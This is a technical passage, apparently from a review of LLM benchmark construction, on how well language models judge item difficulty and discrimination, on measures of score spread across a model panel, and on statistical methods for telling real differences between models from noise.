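The newer models did worse than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 did worse when it reasoned longer. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. GPT-4.1 scored highest of these models, at 0.578. GPT-5 scored 0.41 with minimal reasoning and 0.20 at its default setting. ConvBERT, a much older kind of language model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled items, scored 0.625.

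Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found the same pattern in more than 20 models, in fields including medicine and mathematics. Being good at the problems often made it harder for a model to estimate their difficulty. Teachers call this the curse of knowledge, an expert's trouble remembering what confuses a beginner.

The models' difficulty labels still carry some information. At default settings, GPT-5's labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50, even though its kappa was less than half as high. Every item that GPT-5 labeled medium was in fact medium or hard. It put the items in a sensible order but set the boundaries between levels in the wrong place. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same pattern when language models take the test in place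 of students. Difficulty estimates based on their answers are off in level and span too narrow a range, but they still put the items partly in the right order. Wrong boundaries are less of a problem for a test builder than a wrong order, because someone who generates 500 items and keeps the 50 that the model ranks hardest relies only on the order.

Telling the model to think like a weak student helps in some cases. It raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 on the items without figures. For GPT-4.1, it mostly shifted labels from easy to hard. The model recognised many more hard items but misjudged many more easy ones, so its overall accuracy stayed at about 45%. Li and colleagues also found that models struggled to simulate students' limits even when told which proficiency level to adopt.

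Those studies used items that people wrote, but in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had a model rate its own. They gave GPT-4o the titles of 21 hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and had it write 385 new hard problems with large inputs and tight limits. They then removed any comments about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to label how hard each problem was. It labeled 384 of them medium and one hard.

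GPT-4o also labelled 83% of LeetCode's real hard problems easy, so by its own ratings the problems it invented were harder than the real ones. The experiment didn't have anyone solve the new problems, so it can't settle how hard they were or whether GPT-4o failed to follow the prompt. Tabib and Deedar had also removed the numerical limits from the real problems, and those limits often determine whether a simple method is fast enough. The experiment does show that GPT-4o's idea of "hard" shifted between writing problems and judging them, which makes it a poor basis for a prompt that asks for hard items.

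All of these studies measure difficulty for people, which can differ greatly from difficulty for models, as Humanity's First Exam shows. If a model answers every question on a college admission test correctly and rates them all as easy, its ratings are wrong for students but may be quite accurate for other language models. The human results therefore make it plausible that generators misjudge difficulty for a panel of models, but they don't measure whether this happens.

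### Misjudging which items separate test-takers

A generator that judged difficulty perfectly could still write a useless test, because items with the same pass rate can differ in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested whether models can detect this difference. They used 793 multiple-choice reading questions from Cambridge English exams with known discrimination among real students, measured as the correlation between getting an item right and the total score. They gave 42 models the passage, question, options and correct answer, and asked them to predict the item's discrimination. Each model did this four times, once with no role and once each as a student of low, medium and high proficiency, which gave 168 sets of predictions.

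The predictions were almost unrelated to real discrimination. The exams come in four levels, and within a level the median correlation between the two was 0.012. The best of the 168 attempts reached 0.172, but with that many, one was bound to look better than the rest by chance. Examples with known values taught the models which range of numbers to use but didn't improve their ranking of items within a level.

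Chen and colleagues got better results by using the models' answers instead of their opinions. They treated each of the 168 combinations of model and role as a test-taker, had it answer the questions without the key, and computed how well success on each item correlated with success on the other items of the same level. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.231 with the human values and could be used to flag suspicious items for human review. Reviewing the 20% of items with the lowest estimates would catch 41% of those that discriminate poorly among students, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%.

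Nearly all of that signal came from differences between models. Without roles, the 42 models gave a correlation of 0.210, while the four roles of a single model averaged −0.006. Playing a weak student barely changed the answers, and the accuracy gap between the high and low roles averaged about half a percentage point.

This result also concerns how well items separate students, and the distinction between students and language models matters even more for this mechanism. A correlation of 0.231 is poor if the aim is to replace a trial with students, but it isn't needed to separate language models, because the answers of the 42 models show directly which items separate them. The failure of the direct question is still relevant. Models that can't tell whether an item separates students, even when they are shown the right answer, are unlikely to produce separating items on request, though they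 may be better at judging which items separate other models.

In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), several models each designed test sets from a description of a subject, and a panel of models answered them. Ability to answer questions correlated only moderately with ability to design tests (a rank correlation of about 0.37), so choosing the top model on a leaderboard as the generator helps less than one might expect. This is consistent with the observation that more capable models write harder mathematics problems, because a good test also needs valid questions that separate the test-takers. Test sets with more invalid items tended to have lower discrimination (a correlation of about −0.62), which matters when a builder tries to fix easy items by asking for harder ones.

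### What happens when the prompt asks for harder items

Model-written items can be hard, as the contest problems from AutoCode and the coding sessions in TRACE show. The synthetic benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample also had low saturation, which is evidence against a general rule that model-written items are easy. But the hard items in AutoCode and TRACE came from staged processes with independent checks, not from adding the word "hard" to a prompt.

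Adding that word can lower scores in two very different ways. The flaws may become subtler, or the labels may become wrong. On a yes-or-no test, a model that judges a share *a* of the cases correctly, when a share *e* of the labels is wrong, gets this score if the two kinds of error are unrelated:

score = e + (1 − 2e) × a

A model gains a point whenever its wrong answer happens to match a wrong label, and loses one whenever its correct answer is scored against a wrong label. The difference between two models' scores is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

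Imagine that two models judge 95% and 90% of the experiment plans correctly, and the builder asks the generator for harder ones. If the new flaws are subtler and the labels are right, the scores might fall to 85% and 65%. If the plans are no harder but 15% of the labels are now wrong, the scores fall to 81.5% and 78%. The best model drops by at least 10 points in both cases, so the builder may well conclude that the prompt worked. But in the second case the gap has narrowed from 5 points to 3.5, so the benchmark separates the models less well than before.

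Wrong labels are a particular risk with planted faults because making a fault smaller makes it harder to find, but eventually it stops being a fault. For example, instead of placing the treated plants along the sunny wall of the greenhouse, the generator might place them slightly nearer to the door. Whether that is a serious flaw might depend on the draught, but the plan is labelled "flawed" regardless, and a careful model that judges the difference unimportant loses the point. Sound plans can be mislabelled too, because a generator told to make them look suspicious may accidentally introduce a real problem.

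Multiple-choice tests show the same trade-off in practice. Benchmark builders have tried to make old tests harder by having a language model write more wrong options. Balepur (2026) presents BenchMarker, a tool that checks multiple-choice questions for writing errors that education researchers warn against, and applies it to 12 benchmarks. The added options lowered accuracy, as intended, but also introduced new flaws, including implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. Across the benchmarks, writing errors tended to lower scores and changed the ranking of models by more than chance would.

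Asking a model for harder items is more likely to work when something other than the model's own opinion guarantees that the labels are correct. AutoCode uses a brute-force solution for this. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's ratings of its own problems' quality were unreliable and its predictions of difficulty were only a weak guide, so without the check the system would have had little basis for judging its problems. Experiment plans have no brute-force solution, so a benchmark builder would have to rely on an expert or create the fault by making a known change to a sound plan.

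It also helps to ask for a specific kind of problem instead of a "harder" one. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* starts from guesses about where a model goes wrong, for example on problems that combine coordinate geometry with reading graphs, and prompts for problems of that kind. The generator can follow such a prompt without being able to judge difficulty, because the prompt names the skills to test. But the guesses come from the mistakes of the model under test, so this is no longer direct prompting.

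## How is the spread of scores across models turned into a measure?

A benchmark builder who has changed the prompt or added a stage to the process needs a measure of whether the new items separate the panel of models better than the old ones. Researchers use many such measures, and they can rank the same two benchmarks differently because each depends on slightly different features of the scores.

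Suppose a builder makes three sets of 100 faulty experiment plans and gives them to the same five models. The scores below are detection rates in percent. For simplicity, every model has the same low false-positive rate.

| Model | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 45 | 15 |
| 2 | 98 | 58 | 28 |
| 3 | 98 | 66 | 36 |
| 4 | 99 | 74 | 44 |
| 5 | 99 | 87 | 57 |
| *Mean* | *98.2* | *66* | *36* |

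Direct prompting can produce results like set A. Each model scores 30 points lower on set C than on set B, so set C is harder, but the gaps between the models are the same.

### Measures in points

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest. It is 2 points for A and 42 for both B and C. It's easy to understand, but it uses only two of the five scores.

The *standard deviation* uses all of them. With n models, scores s₁ to sₙ and a mean score of s̄, it is:

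σ = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / n )

In set B, the scores lie 21, 8, 0, 8 and 21 points from the mean. The squares of these distances add up to 1,010, a fifth of that is 202, and the square root is 14.2. Squaring gives models far from the mean extra weight. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 15.9 here. With a small panel, a paper should specify which version it uses.)

The *mean absolute deviation* skips the squaring:

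MAD = Σ|sᵢ − s̄| / n

For set B, this is 58/5 = 11.6 points. AutoBencher, a system that searches for questions on which models differ, uses this measure as its target.

The *mean pairwise difference* leaves out the mean altogether. It averages the gaps between all pairs of models:

MPD = Σ|sᵢ − sⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over all pairs

Set B has ten pairs, whose gaps add up to 200 points, so the average gap is 20. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) calls this average the discriminability index and uses it for ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair proofs in formal logic. Across 24 models, the index was 0.27 for a proof-checking task and 0.34 for a proof-writing task. This means that the proof-writing scores of two models picked at random differ by 34 points on average.

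| Measure, in points | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 42 | 42 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.64 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

All four measures treat B and C as equal, but none counts how many models a test can put in order. If the scores on set B had been 45, 45, 66, 87 and 87, the range would still be 42. The standard deviation would rise to 18.8 and the mean pairwise difference to 25.2, even though two pairs of models would now be tied. These last two measures therefore give a higher value to a test that splits the panel into a strong group and a weak group than to one that ranks every model.

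### Dividing by the mean

Some researchers divide the spread by the mean score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, use the range divided by the mean, which they call relative dispersion:

relative dispersion = (highest − lowest) / s̄

The division is meant to make measures in different units comparable. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, has no upper limit.

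The result is 0.02 for set A, 42/66 = 0.64 for set B and 42/36 = 1.17 for set C. The gaps between models are the same in B and C, but C now appears to separate the models almost twice as well, because dividing by the mean gives a harder benchmark a higher result.

The reward also depends on whether we count successes or failures, even though the models' answers are the same. On set A, the five models missed 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of the faulty plans. The range is still 2 points, but the mean is now 1.8, so the relative dispersion rises from 0.02 to 1.1. The relative dispersion becomes 42/34 = 1.24 for set B and 42/64 = 0.66 for set C, which reverses the order of B and C.

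Dividing the spread by the mean makes sense for a quantity such as time or money, which has a natural zero and no ceiling. Accuracy has a limit at both ends, and there's no obvious reason to measure from the bottom instead of the top. Measures in points avoid this problem because the spread is the same whether we count hits or misses. The logistic scale of ability also avoids it, and gives ranges of about 1.1 for set A, 2.1 for B and 2.0 for C. Set A looks better on this scale than it does in points, but its range depends on the difference between three misses and one, which is far too few to rely on.

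Heineman and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which the ranking of small models predicts the ranking of larger ones. They considered about 20 measures of spread, and many gave similar results once divided by a measure of noise. Spread alone correlated little with how well a benchmark predicted the larger models' ranking, so for their purpose, dividing by noise mattered more than which measure of spread they used.

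### The Discriminability Score

Qian and colleagues combine the standard deviation with a count of pairs. Their Discriminability Score is:

DS = (σ / s̄) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

The first factor is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The second is the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points, which lowers the score when many models are nearly tied. Every pair in set B differs by at least 8 points, so the share is 1 and the score is 14.2/66, or about 0.22. For set C, the score is 14.2/36, or about 0.39. The largest gap in set A is 2 points, so no pair counts and the score is 0.

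The 2-point threshold works sensibly for set A but can be too loose or too strict elsewhere. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one answer changes a score by 3.3 points, so any two models that aren't tied pass the threshold. Near the maximum score, the threshold can be too strict, because a model that misses 1% of flaws and one that misses 3% don't count as different, even when the test is long enough to establish the difference.

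The next table covers seven of their 15 benchmarks, with scores from 11 models. The means, standard deviations and last column come from applying their formula to their published scores. The last column shows what the Discriminability Score would be if we counted wrong answers instead of right ones.

| Benchmark | Scores (%) | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | DS | DS from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
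| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0–62 | 28 | 22.7 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| AIME 2024 | 0–53 | 19 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 11–32 | 23 | 7.8 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 30–89 | 72 | 18.9 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 41–87 | 70 | 14.0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| MATH-500 | 49–87 | 71 | 11.9 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| ARC (school science) | 56–95 | 87 | 10.8 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

IFBench gets a better Discriminability Score than DROP, although its scores are only about half as spread out in points. ARC has the lowest Discriminability Score of all 15 benchmarks, but it would have the highest of these seven if we counted wrong answers instead of right ones. That would be strange, because the top five models on ARC are within 1.8 points of each other. Neither the ranking by right answers nor the ranking by wrong answers is the correct one. OmniMath's good result is more convincing because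 it also has the largest standard deviation in points.

Qian and colleagues also used the score to choose questions. They kept about 35% of them, preferring those that separated models and on which smaller models didn't outperform larger ones. The average Discriminability Score rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Keeping questions of medium difficulty instead raised it just as much. Some of this gain is automatic, because they chose the questions using answers from the same models on which they then measured the spread.

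### The Benchmark Health Index

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rated 158 benchmarks using scores that developers had published for 117 models. Their index has three parts, for discrimination, room left below the ceiling, and adoption by capable models. The discrimination part combines two quantities:

- the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range
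- (P90 − P10)/100, where P90 and P10 are the scores below which 90% and 10% of the models fall

The second quantity excludes the extremes, so it is less sensitive to outliers than the full range. It is also divided by 100 instead of by the mean, so a benchmark doesn't get a higher value just for being harder. It is 0.316 for both B and C and 0.016 for A, using the usual percentile interpolation.

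The first quantity is more doubtful because its threshold shrinks with the range. In set A, 2% of the range is 0.04 points, so any difference counts, and eight of the ten pairs pass, a share of 0.80. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, has a share of 0.75 with 47 models.

Zhu and colleagues then rescale each quantity so that the lowest benchmark in the collection gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and take a weighted average. Adding a benchmark to the collection can therefore change the ratings of the others.

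HumanEval, an old programming test that Zhu and colleagues list as saturated, has a discrimination rating of 0.55, higher than MMLU-Pro's 0.46. The gap between its P10 and P90 scores is slightly smaller than MMLU-Pro's, but only four models have reported results, and all six pairs of those models passed the threshold. HumanEval ranks 113th on the full index and MMLU-Pro ranks 57th, because HumanEval's adoption rating is much lower.

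Changing the threshold from 2% to anything between 0.5% and 5% barely altered the overall ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.958. This suggests that the index as a whole is robust to the choice of threshold. It is weaker evidence for the discrimination part, which makes up only about a third of the index and is the only one of its three parts that uses the threshold.

### How one weak model changes the result

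If the builder adds a sixth model to set A and it finds only 57 of the 100 flaws, the range for set A rises from 2 points to 42, the same as for set B. GPT-5 Nano widened the range in much the same way on the reward-tampering cases in RH-Detect.

Using all the scores doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation of set A rises from 0.75 to 15.4, above set B's 14.2 for the original five models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou recommend the mean pairwise difference partly because it tends to resist outliers better. It does somewhat better here but still rises from 1.0 to 14.4. The Discriminability Score reaches only 0.10, because just five of the 15 pairs are more than 2 points apart.

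A simpler remedy is to compare the best model with the median one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used a normalised version of this gap to screen benchmarks for saturation, and excluded four where it was below 0.05. The unnormalised gap is 1 point for set A, with or without the sixth model, and 21 points for both B and C. The gap doesn't reflect differences among the weaker half of the panel, so it suits a benchmark meant for choosing among strong models.

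The spread among the top models can also be reported separately. On ProofGrid's proof-writing task, the five best models scored between 94% and 99%. The mean pairwise difference between their published scores is 0.024, compared with 0.34 for all 24 models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a benchmark becomes obsolete only when most models score above 90%, and that a few models near the ceiling are no reason to discard it. That's fair if the purpose is to compare models of all levels, but someone choosing between the top five would learn very little from this task.

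*PRISM-VLM* (2026) is a benchmark for small models that process images. Across all 42 models, the range of its overall scores is 99% wider than the average range of 15 older benchmarks. Across the top five commercial models, it is 131% wider, so a few weak models can't explain the difference. But some of the extra width could come from the scoring, because *PRISM-VLM* combines several measurements into its score, while the older benchmarks report accuracy. *PRISM-VLM* relies mainly on a statistical test of which pairs of models differ.

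### Spread within topics

A weak model can also make individual topics look more informative than they are. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, extracted recommended practices from a book on teaching, the US dietary guidelines and a guide to stroke recovery. A language model then wrote short scenarios in which someone fails to follow one of the practices. For example, a lecturer takes weeks to return graded work. The questions ask which practice the person neglected, why the problem arose, or what to do next time.

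Eight models, all old by now, each answered 2,400 questions per field. For each practice, the researchers used a statistical model to predict every model's accuracy, and took the difference between the best and the worst:

spread for a practice = highest predicted accuracy − lowest predicted accuracy

| Field | Median spread per practice | Practices counted as separating models | Range of overall accuracy |
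|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.714 | 35 of 36 | 20.6% to 73.2% |
| Diet | 0.509 | 33 of 55 | 55.0% to 66.9% |

In teaching, most of the spread comes from two weak models. Mixtral 8×7B scored 20.6% on five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.3%. The other six models scored between 67.0% and 73.2%. A large spread on nearly every practice therefore mostly reflects the gap between a competent model and one that did no better than chance.

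In diet, the typical practice had a spread of 51 points, but the models' overall scores differed by only 12. If one model had been best on every practice and another had been worst on every practice, the overall gap would have been much larger. Different models must have led on different practices, so their advantages largely cancelled out in the total. These differences could help someone choose a model for one kind of advice.

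Some of these differences are also luck, because each model answered only about 44 questions per practice. If eight equally good models each had a 60% chance of getting any question right, the best and worst raw scores on a practice would typically be about 20 points apart. This range tends to grow as the panel gets larger, even when the models are equally good, because a larger panel is more likely to include a very lucky or very unlucky model.

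### Cut-offs without a theory

Qian and colleagues say that a Discriminability Score above 0.4 means good differentiation and one below 0.2 means minimal discrimination. They say they found these cut-offs empirically, and don't derive them from an error rate or from the decisions a benchmark should support.

Set C scores 0.39, just below the upper cut-off of 0.40. If we divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the standard deviation, its score rises to 0.44, above the cut-off. The paper's results for MMLU-Pro have a similar problem. The main table gives 0.40, exactly at the cut-off, but applying the paper's formula to the model scores in the appendix gives only about 0.27.

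The uncertainty is also large compared with the distance between the cut-offs. Qian and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recalculates a statistic on many random resamples of the data. For MATH-500, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.52. The measure averaged 0.27 across the resamples, although the main table gives 0.16. For eight of the 15 benchmarks, the interval starts below 0.2 and ends above 0.4, so the data are compatible with either classification.

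Arkoudas and Batzoglou use different bands for the ProofGrid index: a value below 0.05 is strongly saturated, 0.05 to 0.10 is an early sign of compression, 0.10 to 0.20 is healthy, and anything higher is strong discrimination. They describe these bands as practical guidelines without a strict mathematical basis. Set A with the extra weak model has an index of 0.144, which would count as healthy.

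Chen, Le and colleagues based the cut-offs for their benchmark built from guidelines on school grades. They reason that a student who scores 50 out of 100 clearly differs from one who scores 100, so a spread of 0.5 is strong. In their method section, they use 0.5 as the threshold for separating models, but in their results section they describe 0.2 as meaningful and 0.5 as unusually strong. With about 44 questions per practice, chance alone would produce a raw spread of roughly 0.2.

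It's better to base the cut-off on the decision at hand. If a laboratory would pay for a more expensive model only if its flaw-detection score were at least 5 points higher, it needs to know how many pairs in the panel differ by at least that much, and how sure it can be of those differences. All ten pairs in set B differ by 5 points or more, while none in set A do.

### Different scoring rules

Guessing compresses scores. Suppose one model knows the answer to 20% of the questions and another knows 60%, and both guess on the rest. If they have to write the answer themselves and a lucky guess is nearly impossible, they score 20% and 60%, a gap of 40 points. With four options, the expected scores are 40% and 70%. On a yes-or-no test they are 60% and 80%, so the gap is half as large as it was without guessing. To undo this, we can rescale the scores with the guessing rate g:

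corrected score = (score − g) / (1 − g)

On the yes-or-no test, g is 0.5, and the formula converts 60% and 80% back to 20% and 60%. The formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it can't work out the answer. A model that always reports a flaw, or picks a tempting wrong option, doesn't fit this assumption.

*Cetvel* (2025), a collection of Turkish tests, compares tasks by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is roughly the mean difference between pairs of model scores divided by twice the mean score. The coefficient was only 0.090 for multiple-choice questions and 0.080 for text classification, while grammar correction and translation separated the models much more. Guessing may explain part of this result. Models can gain points by guessing on the first two kinds of task, which raises the mean and narrows the gaps, but they can't easily guess a corrected or translated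 sentence. The tasks could also differ for other reasons, and the coefficients alone aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the format.

The strictness of the scoring can matter even more. Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked the same proofs with a strict program and with a lenient one that overlooks slips such as a missing semicolon. Their published scores give these mean pairwise differences:

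| Proof checker | All 24 models | Five best models under lenient checking |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Strict | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Across the whole panel, the lenient checker separates models slightly better, but among the five best models, the strict checker's index is nearly seven times as high. Some of this extra spread comes from differences in how carefully models follow an unfamiliar notation, which is an advantage only if the test is supposed to measure that.

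*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect in questions about Indian financial regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on two of the four question types when a program scored answers by exact match with the expected text. The gap narrowed sharply when a judge also decided whether answers were right.

Some tests have no maximum score, such as games in which a model earns points. Zhu and colleagues divide every score on these tests by 1.25 times the best one so far, which puts the best model at 80 out of 100. A factor of 2 would put it at 50 and shrink every gap between models by more than a third, so the spread of these rescaled scores isn't comparable with a spread in accuracy.

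### What a benchmark paper should report

The most useful thing a paper can publish is every model's score, with the model's exact version and settings. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer, leave out a weak model, or count misses instead of hits. The figures above for ProofGrid's top five models and the discrepancy for MMLU-Pro could be calculated only because the papers included full tables. For a test with planted faults, a full table gives each model's detection rate and false-positive rate separately.

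The range and the mean pairwise difference, both in points, summarize the spread in a way that is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on whether we count correct or incorrect answers. A benchmark paper should report both for the whole panel and for its strongest models, choosing the strongest from earlier results so that chance on the new test doesn't affect which models are included. It should also state the number of items, the scoring rule and the score expected from guessing. If it uses the Discriminability Score or another ratio, it should report the mean score alongside it.

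A spread of 20 points is hard to judge on its own, so the builder should run the same panel on an established benchmark for the same ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also advise holding the panel fixed when comparing tasks. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests how well language models can build benchmarks, uses a spread ratio to compare the separation on the generated test with that on a reference test. A ratio near 1 means that both tests separate the models to a similar degree, and a lower ratio means that the differences are smaller on the generated test. *EvalBuilder* also checks models whose reference scores were unavailable during construction, which guards against a test that fits only the panel used to build it.

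The spread ratio can reveal a problem that comparing rankings would miss. If set A were a generated substitute for set B, it would rank the models in the same order apart from two ties, but the ratio of their standard deviations would be 0.75/14.2, or about 0.05.

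## How can a real spread be told from noise?

Equally good models rarely get equal scores. If five models each have a 98% chance of finding the flaw in any faulty plan, then on 100 plans one of them might miss four flaws and another none, purely by luck. The *standard error* measures how large this luck typically is. For a model with a true detection rate of p on n items, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

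With p = 0.98 and n = 100, the standard error is 1.4 points. The highest and lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so the highest and lowest scores of five equally good models would typically differ by 2.33 × 1.4 = 3.3 points.

| True rate of all five models | Items | Standard error | Expected range by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
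| 98% | 200 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 98% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

In Set A, the example from the previous section, scores ranged from 97% to 99% on 100 plans. Equal models would typically differ by more than these 2 points, even on 200 plans. Five models with the same true rate of 98% would be at least 2 points apart on 100 plans about 92% of the time.

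These figures assume that the models' errors are unrelated. If models tend to miss the same plans, their scores stay closer together, because an unusually hard batch lowers all the scores at once.

### Subtracting the chance variance

If true scores and errors are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the observed scores, so we can estimate the true variance by subtraction:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n

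The next table does this for sets A and B, in squared points. The observed variance is calculated by dividing by the number of models minus one, which avoids underestimating it in a small panel.

| | Set A (97% to 99%) | Set B (45% to 87%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 0.7 | 252.5 |
| Variance expected from chance | 1.8 | 20.4 |
| Left over | less than 0 | 232.1 |
| Reliability (left over / observed) | 0 | 0.92 |

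Chance would produce more spread than set A shows, but it accounts for only 8% of the variance in set B. If the same scores had come from 200 plans, the chance variance would be half as large. Set B's reliability would rise to 0.96, but chance would still account for all of the spread in set A.

This doesn't prove that the models in set A are equally good, because a hundred plans are too few to rule out small differences. If the models' true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point, their scores would still bunch this tightly about one time in eleven.

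### Comparing two models

A reliability of 0.92 describes the panel as a whole, and two particular models can still be too close to call. Models 3 and 4 in set B scored 66% and 74%. If each had answered its own sample of plans, the standard error of the difference would be:

SE(difference) = √(SE₃² + SE₄²) = √(4.7² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.5 points

The usual rule asks for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 12.7 points here. The 8-point gap falls well short.

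Both models judged the same plans, so we can compare them plan by plan. Plans where both models caught the flaw or both missed it don't help us decide which model is better. Suppose model 4 caught ten flaws that model 3 missed, and model 3 caught two that model 4 missed. If the models were equally good, each of these twelve disagreements would be like a coin toss, and twelve tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only 3.9% of the time. That makes the models a *separable pair* at the 5% level. If they had instead disagreed on 30 plans, split 19 to 11, the gap would still be 8 points, but a split at least this uneven would happen 20% of the time. This procedure is the exact form of *McNemar's test*.

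It also shows that a short test has little power to separate models with near-perfect scores. Five disagreements that all favor the same model still happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so a significant result requires at least six. A model that scores 95% or more on 100 plans has missed at most five, so two such models can never be a separable pair. In set A, the worst model missed three flaws and the best missed one, so they disagreed on two to four flaws, too few for a significant result.

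Pairing helps more when the models make similar errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about equal to that of one model's score. That makes it about 1.4 times smaller than the unpaired standard error. For models 3 and 4, it would be about 4.6 points, and a gap of 8 points would just miss significance.

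### Resampling the items

These formulas work for plain accuracy, but many benchmarks use scores with no simple formula for the standard error, such as F1 or a combination of several measurements. For these, the *bootstrap* can be used. From a benchmark of 100 plans, a computer draws 100 at random with replacement, so some plans appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates both models' scores on the same resampled plans, which keeps the comparison paired, and records the difference. It repeats this a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences all lie on one side of zero, the two models count as separable.

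The bootstrap fails when a model gets a perfect score. A model that found every flaw in the test also finds every flaw in each resampled test, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the score had no uncertainty. A Wilson interval works better for rates near 0% or 100%. For a perfect score on 100 items, it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

### Related items and repeated runs

Resampling single plans assumes that each one is separate evidence. Directly prompted items often aren't, as in the earlier example of 50 plans built on five flaws. The remedy is to resample whole groups of plans that share a flaw, so that all ten plans with uneven sunlight are included or left out together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this. With only five groups, though, even this gives a very rough answer, and the builder needs more kinds of flaw.

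The size of the correction varies a lot. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals by four models in 200 groups of six comparisons, each group sharing the same background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated stronger links between questions and found that the correct standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the usual one.

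Another source of noise is the model itself, which may catch a flaw on one try and miss it on the next. Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking each question K times and averaging divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged, so ten runs on 50 plans give a less precise score than one run on 500 plans.

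Averaging is still often worthwhile, because Wang found that in paired comparisons prediction noise is usually the larger part. HumanEval, the old programming test, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, these are the differences needed for significance at the 5% level:

| Comparison | One run | Averaged over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

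Some benchmark papers run a model several times and report only how much its total score varies. This measures only the prediction noise. Suppose two models each give the same answers on every run, and get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeated runs would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

Published error bars often leave out some of this noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A stated margin of 2 points would then be 3.3 to 5 points. The same paper compares two sets of answers from the same model as if they came from different models, a check that any benchmark builder could copy. A sound procedure should rarely find a difference.

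### Testing many pairs at once

A panel of five models has ten pairs, and a panel of 42 has 861. If all 42 models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 43 false separations on average.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, brought this down to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects slightly more real differences, because it relaxes the threshold each time a pair is found to differ significantly. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false differences among those reported, instead of the chance of reporting any false difference.

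For set B, unpaired tests separate seven of the ten pairs of models before correction and five after Holm's method. The two pairs lost to the correction are the models scoring 58% and 74% and those scoring 74% and 87%. The tests never separate the three pairs of neighboring models at the lower end, which have gaps of 8 or 13 points.

Mandujano Reyes also applied the corrections to real answers from six small, old models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best model scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three was so close to the threshold that it was not significant under another, equally defensible method.

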